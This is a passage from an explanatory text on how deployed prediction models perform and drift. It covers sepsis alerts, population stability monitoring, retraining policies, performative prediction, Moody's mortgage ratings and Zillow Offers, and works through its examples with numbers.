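The Cull study relied on billing codes, and the new attention to sepsis may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 diagnosed patients die, the death rate is 20%. If staff then diagnose 50 more mild cases and all survive, the rate falls to 13% with the same 20 deaths. Epic also cites a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated Epic's system with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. Wong and colleagues did not set out to measure outcomes, so their study can't show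 whether the second version saves lives.

It isn't clear that the first version of Epic's model improved on simpler alerts. TechTarget describes a five-hospital comparison of the model with older scores such as SIRS, which counts warning signs like an abnormal temperature or heart rate. Epic's model scored better on balanced accuracy at higher thresholds, but its alerts came later and it missed more cases. The comparison measured detection, so it doesn't show which alert led to fewer deaths.

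Other sepsis models have more encouraging results, but the evidence on deaths has similar weaknesses. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026), a systematic review, discusses TREWS, a warning system from Johns Hopkins. Patients whose care teams confirmed the alert within three hours had a relative reduction of 18.7% in hospital deaths compared with those whose teams did not. Teams may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or to patients who are obviously infected, and either could affect survival. A before-and-after study of a deep learning model found a 17% relative reduction in deaths after adjusting for the mix of patients, the season and longer-term trends. Neither study assigned patients at random. A 2022 trial by Tarabichi and colleagues of a sepsis warning system in an emergency department was randomised, but it focused on how soon patients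 received antibiotics. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* describes how Duke introduced its Sepsis Watch model but has no data on whether patients benefited.

The Epic Deterioration Index, another Epic model, predicts which patients on a ward are likely to need intensive care or die. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Nahass and colleagues studied a system in which a high score automatically called the hospital's rapid response team. They found that the system was associated with more calls and fewer deaths, though the association could have other causes. The index had a pooled AUROC of only 0.79 in Patel and colleagues' review, lower than the second sepsis model achieved at any of its four sites, so sending a team to the bedside may have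 mattered as much as the accuracy of the score.

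## Changes in the data after deployment and how they are detected

A model that passes its tests may stay in use for years while the conditions around it change. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital had to switch off a sepsis alert that began giving spurious warnings when the COVID-19 pandemic changed the mix of patients. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) cites the case as a reason to keep checking models after deployment. *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) describes less noticeable "silent failures", in which software keeps producing predictions without any warning although the conditions it relies on no longer hold.

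### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let x stand for the facts a model receives about a case and y for the outcome it predicts. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives the probability of each combination, and it splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x).

P(x) describes how often each kind of case arrives. P(y|x), which a predictive model is built to estimate, is the chance of each outcome given the facts of a case.

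Covariate shift is a change in P(x) while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose the company with the invoice checker opens a factory abroad, and the share of its invoices that come from foreign suppliers rises from 5% to 40%. This is covariate shift if each invoice is as likely to be fraudulent as an identical one was last year. The model may still do worse overall, because only 5% of the invoices it was trained on were foreign.

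Label shift is a change in P(y), the overall frequency of each outcome, while P(x|y) stays the same, so fraudulent and honest invoices each look as they did before. If the police arrest a gang and fraud drops from 5% of invoices to 1%, the model's scores become too high. Anyone who knows the new frequency can correct the scores, without changing their order, by multiplying the odds of fraud by (1/99)/(5/95), or about 0.19. A score of 34% then becomes 9%, and a score of 10% becomes 2%, which is below the 5% threshold for holding an invoice.

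Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), which means the same facts now predict a different outcome. For example, fraudsters may learn that the company closely checks invoices just under the approval limit and start sending smaller ones. Label shift also changes P(y|x), but one multiplication corrects for it. Concept shift has no such general correction, because the old data don't contain the new relationship.

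Ji and colleagues found all three kinds of change in the records of a US health insurer. The share of patients who had a colonoscopy within three months fell from 1.2% to 0.8% in 2020, which they class as label shift. In the same year, visits to doctors' offices fell and remote consultations rose. Claims for common conditions such as diabetes fell while prescriptions for the drugs that treat them rose, so a model that relied on recent diagnoses would have underestimated how ill many patients were. The clearest concept shift came in 2019, when Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, stopped paying for inpatient consultations. The share of patients with congestive heart failure who had one fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, although their health had presumably not improved.

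Faults in a data pipeline, the software that collects and delivers the model's inputs, can look like real-world changes. If an update starts sending invoice amounts in cents instead of dollars, every invoice appears 100 times larger. Retraining would be the wrong response, since the new model would learn to expect cents and fail again when somebody repaired the pipeline.

Real faults in the data are often subtle. Ji and colleagues traced an apparent shift in a measure of kidney function to laboratories switching to a new formula, which the database recorded under a different code. A model could correctly predict a poor result and still be marked wrong because the result appeared under the other code. When the researchers merged the measure's six codes into one outcome, the 2017 and 2018 models both had an AUROC of about 0.91 on 2018 data. *A critical review of existing and new population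 stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar problem in credit scoring. If a new lender looks up the whole population for a marketing campaign, everybody gains a credit enquiry, and a scorecard that treats enquiries as a warning sign will rate everybody as riskier.

### How much models decline

A decline in a system's performance shows up only in tests on data from after its training period. A random sample is still the right test for some uses, such as investigating past transactions for fraud, because the cases to be judged come from the same period as the training cases, as *Beyond IID* (2026) points out.

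*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) compared testing on later data with testing on random samples, using eight industrial datasets that range from about 20,000 records to more than 10 million. The tasks include predicting loan defaults, insurance sales, house prices and grocery delivery times. Models generally scored worse on later data, and their scores varied more from one training run to the next. XGBoost, a popular method that combines many small decision trees, also lost part of its lead over simple neural networks.

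The decline did not occur in every case. Errors in predicting insurance sales and house prices grew over time, and errors in predicting restaurant cooking times rose at particular times of day. Errors in predicting loan defaults at the lender Home Credit fell over time. Rubachev and colleagues explain that outcomes can become easier to predict, which may hide the harm done by an ageing model. A model trained on newer loans would have done better still.

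Ji and colleagues made that comparison by training one model on the previous year's claims and another on the current year's, then testing both on the current year. They counted a shift only if the newer model was significantly better and its AUROC was more than 0.01 higher. The records covered over 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The researchers examined 242 outcomes between 2015 and 2020, which gave 1,010 combinations of outcome and year.

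Of the 1,010 cases, 98 (9.7%) showed a shift, and 62 of those were in 2020. In the remaining cases, a year-old model showed no material disadvantage across the whole population. Of the 36 shifts before the pandemic, 32 concerned laboratory results, and some of these came from changes in how results were recorded, like the one for kidney function.

The study also reports that 93.0% of the combinations had at least one subgroup affected by shift. This is a good reason to check important groups separately, but the figure is less alarming than it sounds, because an algorithm searched for the patients on whom the old model did worst and could use the outcome itself to define them. An insurer would not yet know who would have the outcome, so it could not identify all of these groups in advance.

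Tracking only a model's own score from year to year flagged 72 combinations, but 35 of them showed no shift under the researchers' definition, and the method missed 61 that did. For colonoscopies, the 2019 model scored higher in 2020 than in 2019, although a new model was far better.

Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, measured decline over longer periods with what they call temporal drift matrices. Each row of the matrix is a model trained on all data up to some date, and each column is a period on which they tested it. The average loss on later periods differed widely between tasks:

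| Task and period | Model | Score on data from the latest training period | Average loss on later periods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telling sex from US school portraits, 1905–2013 | Medium convolutional network | 92.8% accuracy | 13.9 points |
| Same | Smallest basic network | 69.3% accuracy | 7.1 points |
| Sorting scientific abstracts by topic, 2000–2025 | Most models | About 97% to 98% AUROC | 2.7 to 3.4 points |

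In a third task, predicting star ratings from the text of Amazon reviews, the models that fitted the training years best again lost the most accuracy. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that these models rely on details specific to their period, such as hairstyles in the portraits. Even after its larger loss, the convolutional network was still right about 79% of the time on later portraits, compared with 62% for the basic model, so an organisation shouldn't necessarily choose the steadier model. None of these tasks is an organisational decision, so the figures are a poor guide to how fast a bank's or a hospital's model will lose accuracy.

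### The population stability index

Outcomes take time to arrive, so organisations also watch the inputs. Banks commonly use the population stability index (PSI), which compares the share of cases in each bin when the builders developed the model with the share now. If e is the expected share from development and a is the actual share,

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a/e).

| Score bin | Expected share | Actual share | (a − e) ln(a/e) |
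| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 50% | 35% | 0.053 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 35% | 0.084 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.137 |

The index is about 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. Du Pisanie and colleagues prefer to explain the result to managers with a simpler measure, the overlap, which is the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each bin. Here the smaller shares are 35%, 30% and 20%, so 85% of the two distributions coincide.

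The rule of thumb does not account for the number of cases or bins. With ten equal bins and 100 cases a day, chance alone will push the index above 0.1 on more than a third of days. With 10,000 cases a day, chance hardly affects it. A standard significance test, by contrast, can flag trivial changes when there are many cases. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%, and the test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, though few lenders would consider the change important. The index also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one period and occupied in the other.

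A more serious limitation is that the index does not use data on outcomes. Suppose the model flags invoices in the high bin, and the company's 1,000 monthly invoices fall into the same three bins before and after fraudsters change their methods.

| Score bin | Invoices in either month | Frauds before | Frauds after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 500 | 5 | 40 |
| Medium | 300 | 5 | 5 |
| High | 200 | 40 | 5 |

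Every share is the same as before, so the PSI is zero. The total number of frauds is also unchanged. But the model's sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 10%, and its AUROC has fallen from 0.83 to 0.35, which is worse than guessing.

Conversely, the index can rise without any loss of accuracy. Du Pisanie and colleagues note that the index can't distinguish a real change in customers from a change in measurement, or show how either affects the predictions. They also warn against watching only the average predicted risk, because changes in different attributes can cancel each other out.

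### Waiting for outcomes

Only outcomes can reveal the change in the fraud example, and they often arrive late. Du Pisanie and colleagues define default as missing three payments within 12 months, so a bank that expects five defaults among 100 new customers has to wait a year for the full count.

The number of defaults among a month's loans depends partly on chance. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans every month, each with a 5% predicted chance of default, and treats the loans as independent. It can choose how many defaults among one month's loans will raise an alarm.

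| Alarm at | Average time between false alarms if the risk stays at 5% | Average number of monthly groups needed to notice that the risk has doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 defaults | 8 months | 1.3 |
| 10 defaults | 3 years | 1.8 |
| 12 defaults | 19 years | 3.4 |

With a stricter alarm, analysts waste less time on false alarms, but more bad loans get through before anyone notices. The year's wait for outcomes must be added to every figure in the last column, so in this example the lender would gain more from a good early signal, such as a first missed payment, than from fine-tuning the alarm. Real defaults also cluster when a local employer closes, which would make false alarms more frequent than in the table.

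Checking many inputs every day produces more false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) reports that the population stability index (PSI) raised false alarms on nearly every day of a 30-day period when each day had fewer than 200 cases. A Bonferroni correction, which makes each test stricter to allow for the number of tests, reduced false alarms from the statistical detectors but also made them less likely to detect real changes.

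Other monitors keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen limit, however long they run. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) tested several in simulation, and all stayed within their limit. One design raised the alarm sooner than a simpler version in 77% of the runs compared and later in 5%, but the simpler version detected the change in more runs overall.

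Organisations never learn some outcomes, such as whether an unchecked invoice was fraudulent or whether an applicant refused by a bank would have repaid. One remedy for the invoices is to check a small random sample of those the model doesn't flag. In the fraud example, randomly checking 100 of the 800 unflagged invoices each month would find about one fraud before the change and between five and six afterwards. At $50 each, the checks would cost $5,000 a month, which would probably seem reasonable next to the losses from missed fraud.

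### Responses to a detected change

Once an organisation has ruled out a data fault, recalibration is usually the easiest response. It adjusts the probabilities to match recent outcomes without changing the order of the cases, which suits label shift well. In the fraud example it would be useless, because the low bin now has the most fraud, and the best correction that preserves the order would give every invoice the same 5% chance of fraud.

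A model can learn a new order through retraining if enough recent outcomes exist. Retraining on a fixed schedule is easy to plan and doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem, but it may replace a good model for no reason or leave a bad one in place for months. Retraining on a trigger responds faster if the trigger works.

Developers often hold back the newest records to choose between versions of a model. Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, found on the same eight industrial datasets that this makes later predictions worse, because the model is not trained on the records most similar to those it will be used on. Their method trains on the newest records and uses other records to choose between versions. A lender can only partly use this method, because the outcomes of its newest loans are not yet known.

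Attempts to avoid collecting new outcomes have had little success. Rubachev and colleagues tried two techniques meant to make models robust to shift, but neither improved on an ordinary neural network. Ji and colleagues tried using only the inputs that had changed least and filling in missing inputs, but neither solved the problems of 2020.

An organisation can also let the model abstain on doubtful cases and pass them to an employee. This limits the damage only if the model can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong and staff have time to handle them. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) describes a stock-ranking system that was retrained in response to alerts rather than on a fixed schedule. The system was meant to abstain when a monitoring measure fell below 0.20. The measure never fell below 0.247 during a disruption in spring 2026, but a separate rule for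 reducing risk cut the system's positions so far that it almost stopped trading. This is a self-reported account of one system, but it shows why an organisation shouldn't depend on a single cut-off.

If nobody trusts the model's scores, the organisation can fall back on a simpler rule, such as holding every invoice from a supplier with new bank details. The rule will be less accurate than the model was at its best, but staff can see what it depends on and change it within an hour. The organisation has to keep the rule ready and make sure staff remain familiar with it, which is easy to neglect while the model is working well.

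Withdrawing a system is the right choice when it can't be repaired quickly and wrong advice is worse than none, as the Michigan hospital decided about its sepsis alert. But many systems are hard to withdraw. A hospital can go back to relying on its nurses, but a retailer that uses software to order 100,000 products can't easily go back to ordering them by hand.

### Stability against the cost of intervention

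Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, propose a method for choosing between some of these responses. They describe a model's reliability each year by two numbers, its AUROC (A) and its calibration error (C), the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies. Volatility is the average yearly movement in the two:

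V = average of |A(t) − A(t−1)| + |C(t) − C(t−1)|.

If the AUROC falls from 0.66 to 0.64 and the calibration error rises from 0.02 to 0.03, that year adds 0.03 to the total performance loss, the sum of the two changes. The analysis compares this loss with the cost of intervening, which is 1 unit for a recalibration and 5 for retraining.

Each year the method calculates a drift score from the changes in the model's inputs. If the score is low, the method leaves the model alone. If the score is moderate, it recalibrates the model only if the calibration error has passed an alarm level. If the score is high, it retrains the model, and also recalibrates it if either measure of reliability is poor. Rahman and Tabassum tried 69 pairs of drift thresholds and chose the pair that gave the least volatility at a cost of no more than 15.

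The test of the method used 1.35 million loans, about 20% of which ended in default. The first model was trained on loans made before 2010, and each policy was followed through nine yearly groups from 2010 to 2018.

| Policy | Average AUROC | Average calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
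| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Intervene on a trigger | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The triggered policy retrained the model once and recalibrated it twice. It kept more than half of the AUROC gain from yearly retraining at about a quarter of the cost. The listed actions account for only 7 of the policy's 12 cost units. The other 5 would match a charge for training the first model, but the policy of never updating doesn't include that charge. Yearly recalibration improved the average calibration error but made the results less steady, perhaps because each correction was fitted to quirks in the previous year's data.

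The claim that the triggered policy is more stable is weak. Its 95% interval for volatility, 0.026 to 0.069, is almost the same as the interval for yearly retraining, 0.028 to 0.066. Rahman and Tabassum obtained these intervals by resampling the nine years at random. This breaks up the order of the years, although volatility measures change from one year to the next. The interval for never updating starts at 0.033, so it excludes that policy's own result of 0.032. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the thresholds using the same years on which they scored the policy, and assumed that each year's defaults were known in time for the next decision.

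Volatility is a questionable goal because it counts improvements against a policy as much as declines, and a model that is equally bad every year has zero volatility. When Rahman and Tabassum counted only the harmful changes, yearly retraining did slightly better than the triggered policy. Their costs also leave out losses on bad loans. On a portfolio of this size, the extra 0.02 of AUROC from yearly retraining may well save a lender more money than the retraining costs.

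### Prediction intervals and their guarantee

Conformal prediction gives a range of outcomes with a stated chance of containing the true one, which can help an organisation decide when to abstain. Suppose a manufacturer forecasts how many days each delivery will take. It takes 99 past deliveries that were not used to build the model and sorts their forecast errors by size, ignoring whether each delivery came earlier or later than forecast. If the 90th smallest error is three days, the manufacturer gives every new forecast a margin of three days either way. A planner could then phone the supplier whenever the range extends past the date the factory needs the part.

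The range will contain the true delivery time at least 90% of the time if the 99 old deliveries and the new one are exchangeable. *Beyond IID* defines this as having a joint distribution that stays the same when the cases are reordered. The new error is then equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks by size, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. In general, for n past cases and a permitted miss rate α, the margin is the past error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the errors are ranked from smallest to largest. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the ranges will then be too wide to be useful.

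Shift breaks the guarantee because the new case no longer comes from the same source as the old ones. If the errors are normally distributed and a port strike doubles their spread, the three-day margin will cover only 59% of deliveries instead of 90%. The basic method does not widen the range in response. Some versions widen it after each miss, but they need prompt outcome data, so they would help more with deliveries than with loans.

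Even without shift, the 90% is an average over all cases. If nine in ten deliveries are domestic and the range covers 93% of them, it can reach 90% overall while covering only about 60% of the foreign ones. A larger share of foreign orders would then lower overall coverage, even if each kind of delivery were as predictable as before.

### Moody's and algorithmic inertia

These methods all assume that an organisation will make a real correction once it sees a change. Moody's, a credit rating agency, had good reason to do so because judging changes in the economy was part of its business. But in a summary published by Warwick Business School, the management researchers Omid Omidvar, Vern Glaser and Mehdi Safavi use its ratings before the 2008 financial crisis to illustrate "algorithmic inertia". They use the term for cases where an organisation uses a model to take account of change but fails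 to keep up with it.

In 2000 Moody's introduced M3 Prime, a model for rating securities made from bundles of home loans. It estimated how much a bundle would lose and how much protection against losses a security needed to earn the top rating, AAA. An analyst took the results to a committee, which set the rating.

Lenders then relaxed their standards and asked for less proof of income, but the model was still based on the assumption that new technology for processing applications was also helping lenders to judge risk. It also used borrowers' credit scores as the main predictor of default, while borrowers were finding ways to inflate them. The same score now went with a higher risk, which is a concept shift. A managing director who sat on a senior credit committee later told the official inquiry that the committee had never discussed the decline in lending standards.

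Moody's responded to the growth of subprime lending, which is lending to people with weaker credit records, by introducing a model called M3 Subprime in 2006. It estimated how subprime losses build up over time by extrapolating from losses on prime loans, rather than using data on subprime loans. The researchers call this "superficial remodeling". Moody's chief credit officer said the changes were meant to make the model cheaper and more efficient, profitable and versatile, but did not list accuracy as an aim.

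Other safeguards failed as well. Moody's tested the bundles against 1,250 simulated economic scenarios, but the simulation was based on historical patterns and analysts did not update it. The people who built the model worked separately from the committees that used it. When a result looked wrong, committee members adjusted it using their own rules, and few of them understood how the model worked. Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of its AAA mortgage-backed securities, and in 2017 it agreed to pay $864 million to settle claims by the US government, 21 states and the District of Columbia.

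The account draws on detailed interviews under oath, but it covers only one firm, which the researchers chose because it failed. Inertia is also hard to separate from incentives in this case. Moody's wanted more of a fast-growing market, and a stricter model might have lost it business, so some of the apparent failure to adapt may have been deliberate. The researchers recommend writing down a model's assumptions and revisiting them, planning for scenarios outside the model, and putting someone who understands both the data and the business in charge, but they haven't tested these measures.

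Routine retraining might not have helped Moody's either. Few of the new loans had been through a national fall in house prices, so even the latest records showed little sign of the coming losses. The researchers suggest that Moody's could have used M3 Prime only for the loans it suited and required more human judgement for bundles of poorer ones.

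## Predictions that change the outcomes they predict

Moody's model went wrong because lenders and borrowers changed their behaviour. An advisory system can cause such a change itself, because people act on its predictions and their actions affect what happens next. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) calls these predictions performative. In its example, a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

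### Readmissions, credit scores and refused loans

Advice based on a prediction sometimes prevents the predicted event. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of models that predict which patients will soon be back in hospital after discharge. A high score prompts follow-up care, which keeps the patient at home. Suppose that a group of patients has a 30% chance of returning, and that the hospital phones everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. With the calls, only 15% return. The next year's model, trained on these records, puts the risk for such patients at 15%, so the hospital stops phoning them and 30% return. The model after that puts the risk at 30% again. Each model's estimate is correct for the previous year but wrong for the year in which the hospital uses it, because the calls have since started or stopped.

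A prediction can also bring about the event it predicts. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. If doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because the estimate is high, the patient may die as a result, and the prediction will appear correct in the hospital's records.

People also adapt to scores. A patient who knows that high scores lead to extra care may exaggerate symptoms in the discharge interview. Perdomo and colleagues simulated similar behaviour with credit data. Their simulated applicants could change some facts about themselves, such as their number of open credit lines, but not others, such as their age. They changed each changeable fact in proportion to the weight the model gave it, and the changes had no effect on whether they repaid. The old relationship between those facts and default therefore no longer held as soon as the bank relied on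 it.

A bank can't observe whether the applicants it refuses would have repaid. This problem, known as selective labels, makes mistaken refusals last longer than mistaken approvals. Suppose a bank earns $500 on a loan that is repaid and loses $4,500 on a default, so it lends when the predicted risk of default is below 10%. If its model puts a group of applicants at 5% when their true risk is 15%, the bank lends to them, sees the defaults and corrects the model. If the model puts another group at 30% when their true risk is 8%, the bank refuses them all and never sees the repayments that would reveal the error.

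Finally, the other party to a deal may accept only the offers that favour it. This adverse selection may have contributed to the losses of Zillow Offers, the home-buying business discussed below.

### When retraining settles down

Organisations usually respond to shifting data by retraining, and Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this succeeds if the model itself causes the shift. Let θ stand for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once the organisation uses that model. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures the model's error on a case z. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data it brings about:

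PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would fit the data from D(θ) better, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

Suppose a website predicts how many minutes visitors will watch a video, and displays the video more prominently when the prediction is high. The average viewing time is 10 minutes plus half the current prediction. If the first model predicts 0, visitors watch for 10 minutes on average, so the next model predicts 10. Visitors then watch for 15 minutes on average, and so on. The table shows the results for a multiplier of one half and for some others.

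| Multiplier | Predictions in successive rounds | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0, 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75 | Approaches 20 |
| 1.5 | 0, 10, 25, 47.5, 81.25 | Grows without limit |
| −0.5 | 0, 10, 5, 7.5, 6.25 | Approaches 6.67 |
| −1 | 0, 10, 0, 10, 0 | Alternates for ever |

With a multiplier of 0.5, the stable prediction is 20, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. Each round halves the gap between the prediction and 20. Negative multipliers describe predictions that make the predicted outcome less likely, such as a forecast of light traffic that attracts drivers to a road.

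Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε limits how far the data move when the model's settings change by one unit. The loss must curve upwards around its minimum, and γ is the least sharply it can curve. β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the settings or the data change. In the video example with squared error, γ and β are both 2 and ε is the size of the multiplier, so the multiplier must lie between −1 and 1. Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail to settle if any one of their assumptions is dropped. The hospital's phone calls break one of these assumptions, because a tiny change in predicted risk around 20% starts or stops the calls.

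### Why a stable prediction can be a bad one

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts would invalidate themselves. Three economists responded in 1954 by showing that if the outcome varies continuously with the prediction, at least one prediction will come true even after everyone has heard it (recounted in the survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023).

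More than one prediction may be stable, meaning that acting on it makes it come true, and some stable predictions are worse than others. Suppose that 5% of a bank's borrowers default at the normal interest rate and 20% at a high one, and the bank charges the high rate when predicted risk exceeds 10%. Predictions of 5% and 20% are both stable. A bank that starts from 20% will see 20% of its borrowers default and will have no reason to doubt its model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them.

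Even the model with the lowest performative risk may be bad for the people it scores. Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that the optimal model can differ from the stable one, and the same formula works for borrowers. Suppose a bank lends to two equally large groups, whose default rates are 70% and 30% if it makes no distinction between them. Each group's rate moves further from 50% by a fifth of the gap between its predicted rate and 50%. The stable predictions, 75% and 25%, match the resulting rates exactly. If the bank instead predicts 83% and 17%, the rates become about 77% and 23%. The predictions are now too extreme, yet their average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183 because outcomes have become easier to predict. A bank that judged its model only by this error would choose the one that pushes more of the riskier group into default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call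 this way of reducing error steering, as opposed to learning.

### The signals that retraining favours

The guarantee from Perdomo and colleagues covers only weak feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, deals with strong feedback by assuming that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video. Hardt calls this part the stable signal. However small it is compared with the model's own influence, retraining moves towards it if the developers keep predictions from growing too large. They can do this by rescaling the predictions after each round or by adding a penalty on large ones, known as regularisation. With a penalty of size δ, the update in the video example becomes

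next prediction = (10 + multiplier × current prediction)/(1 + δ).

Suppose two videos both have a multiplier of 1.5, and δ is 1. Video A's quality is worth 10 minutes and video B's is worth 6, but the first model predicts 0 for A and 30 for B. A's prediction overtakes B's in the sixth round, and the predictions approach 20 and 12. The ranking is now correct, but the predictions are only half the actual watch times of 40 and 24 minutes. That is acceptable for a website that only needs to order its videos, but not for a bank that sets interest rates from predicted risk.

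The ranking is also less reliable if the feedback differs between items, which Hardt allows for in an extension. If A's multiplier were 0.5 and B's stayed at 1.5, the predictions would approach 6.7 for A and 12 for B, so B would stay on top despite being the worse video. Hardt also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data. That assumption fails when a bank refuses a whole group of applicants. Hardt proved these results mathematically but did not test them on a deployed system.

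### Offers that only some owners accept

Suppose a company estimates that 100 similar-looking homes are worth $300,000 each and offers that amount for every one. Half are worth $285,000 and half $315,000, so the estimates are correct on average. If the owners know what their homes are worth and accept any offer of at least that much, the company buys only the $285,000 homes.

| Offer | Homes bought | Average value | Loss per home | Total loss |
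| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $285,000 | 50 | $285,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $300,000 | 50 | $285,000 | $15,000 | $750,000 |
| $315,000 | 100 | $300,000 | $15,000 | $1,500,000 |

A test on all 100 homes would show that the model is unbiased, but the company would still lose money on every purchase at $300,000. Raising the offer to persuade the other owners to sell would double the total loss.

The effect depends on what sellers know and want. If half the owners in each group trust the company's estimate and accept it regardless, the average loss at $300,000 falls to $5,000. If all the owners would give up $15,000 for a quick cash sale, they all accept and the loss disappears. If the homes were worth $30,000 rather than $15,000 more or less than the estimate, the company's loss when sellers are well informed would double. Larger forecast errors give sellers more to exploit, so adverse selection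 is hard to separate from forecast error.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, a US property website, publishes the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a home's value. Through Zillow Offers, it also bought and resold homes. In February 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that the Zestimate would serve as its initial cash offer for eligible homes in more than 20 cities. According to Claims Journal (2021), once an owner accepted, Zillow sent an inspector to check its information about the home, paid cash, made light repairs and relisted it.

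People also influenced the prices. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), a court order in a lawsuit by investors, summarises their allegations, which are not findings by the court. Zillow originally based its offers on an algorithm and the views of pricing analysts. It had a target of 5,000 purchases a month but was falling behind its competitors, so it launched "Project Ketchup" to buy faster. Purchasing managers then allegedly raised the algorithm's price by as much as 7%. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to settle the case for $212.5 million, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*).

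In the third quarter of 2021, Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Zillow's quarterly filing, *Form 10-Q*, shows that the value of the homes it held grew from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion at the end of September. On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, or about $31,000 for each home it bought in the quarter, because it had paid more for those homes than it now expected to sell them for.

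Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices far exceeds what we anticipated". The company's annual filing, *Form 10-K*, also cites limited capacity, other operational problems, and a difficult market for labour and supplies. It reports a pre-tax loss of $881 million for the Homes segment in 2021.

On its November earnings call, Zillow (2021) said it had to forecast prices three to six months ahead and had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even. Its shareholder letter, quoted in ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business*, reported errors in both directions. Zillow's next forecast was wrong too. In November it expected a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter, but write-downs for the whole year came to $407.9 million, only about $104 million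 more than the third-quarter figure. By February, Zillow (2022) was selling the remaining homes faster and on better terms than it had projected. This supports Barton's explanation, although managers also had a reason to prefer it, since an unpredictable market is less embarrassing than deliberate overpayment.

*Zillow Offers' "Volatile Error Rate"*, a teaching case from the University of Virginia, Darden, names adverse selection as one possible reason for the failure. Zillow's annual filing shows that sellers had room to exploit errors. The Zestimate's median error was 2.65% for homes listed for sale but 7.26% for other homes, which are probably the better comparison for owners who sell directly to Zillow. On a home at Zillow's average 2021 selling price of $387,600, an error of 7.26% is about $28,000. Inspectors and analysts should have caught some of these errors. But sellers could also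 refuse low offers in 2020, so selection alone doesn't explain why the losses jumped in one quarter. A direct test would compare the later sale prices of homes whose owners accepted Zillow's offers with those of homes whose owners refused, but no such comparison seems to be public.

Zillow deliberately expanded its buying, putting it "into overdrive" after a record profit in early 2021 (Fortune, 2022). If it had bought only as many homes as it sold in the third quarter, the same loss per home would have led to a write-down of about $95 million. The alleged price increases of up to 7% could also explain part of the loss on each home. An increase of 7% on the average selling price is about $27,000, but the typical increase may have been much smaller. *Zillow's house-flipping unit was vastly overpaying in some cities* (Kahn, 2021) describes a Bank of America analysis of more than 300 of the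 homes. Overpayment that varied by city is consistent with both local forecast errors and local decisions to pay more.

Expansion explains most of the write-down's size. Forecast error, perhaps together with the price increases, best explains its timing. Adverse selection probably made each error more expensive, but the public figures don't show by how much.

### Remedies and what they cost

Exempting a few random cases from the system's decisions has a drawback, as do the random checks on unflagged invoices. If the hospital withholds its phone calls from 100 randomly chosen patients whose risk is 30%, it learns their risk without the calls, but about 15 more of them are readmitted. Withholding may be tolerable for a new programme of unproven value, but not for a treatment known to save lives.

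As a test, the bank can lend to 100 of the applicants it would normally refuse. If their risk is 30%, this costs about $100,000. If it is 8%, the bank makes about $10,000 on the test and can then expect to make $100 on each similar applicant. A bank with 1,000 such applicants a year would recover the cost of a failed test in another group within about a year.

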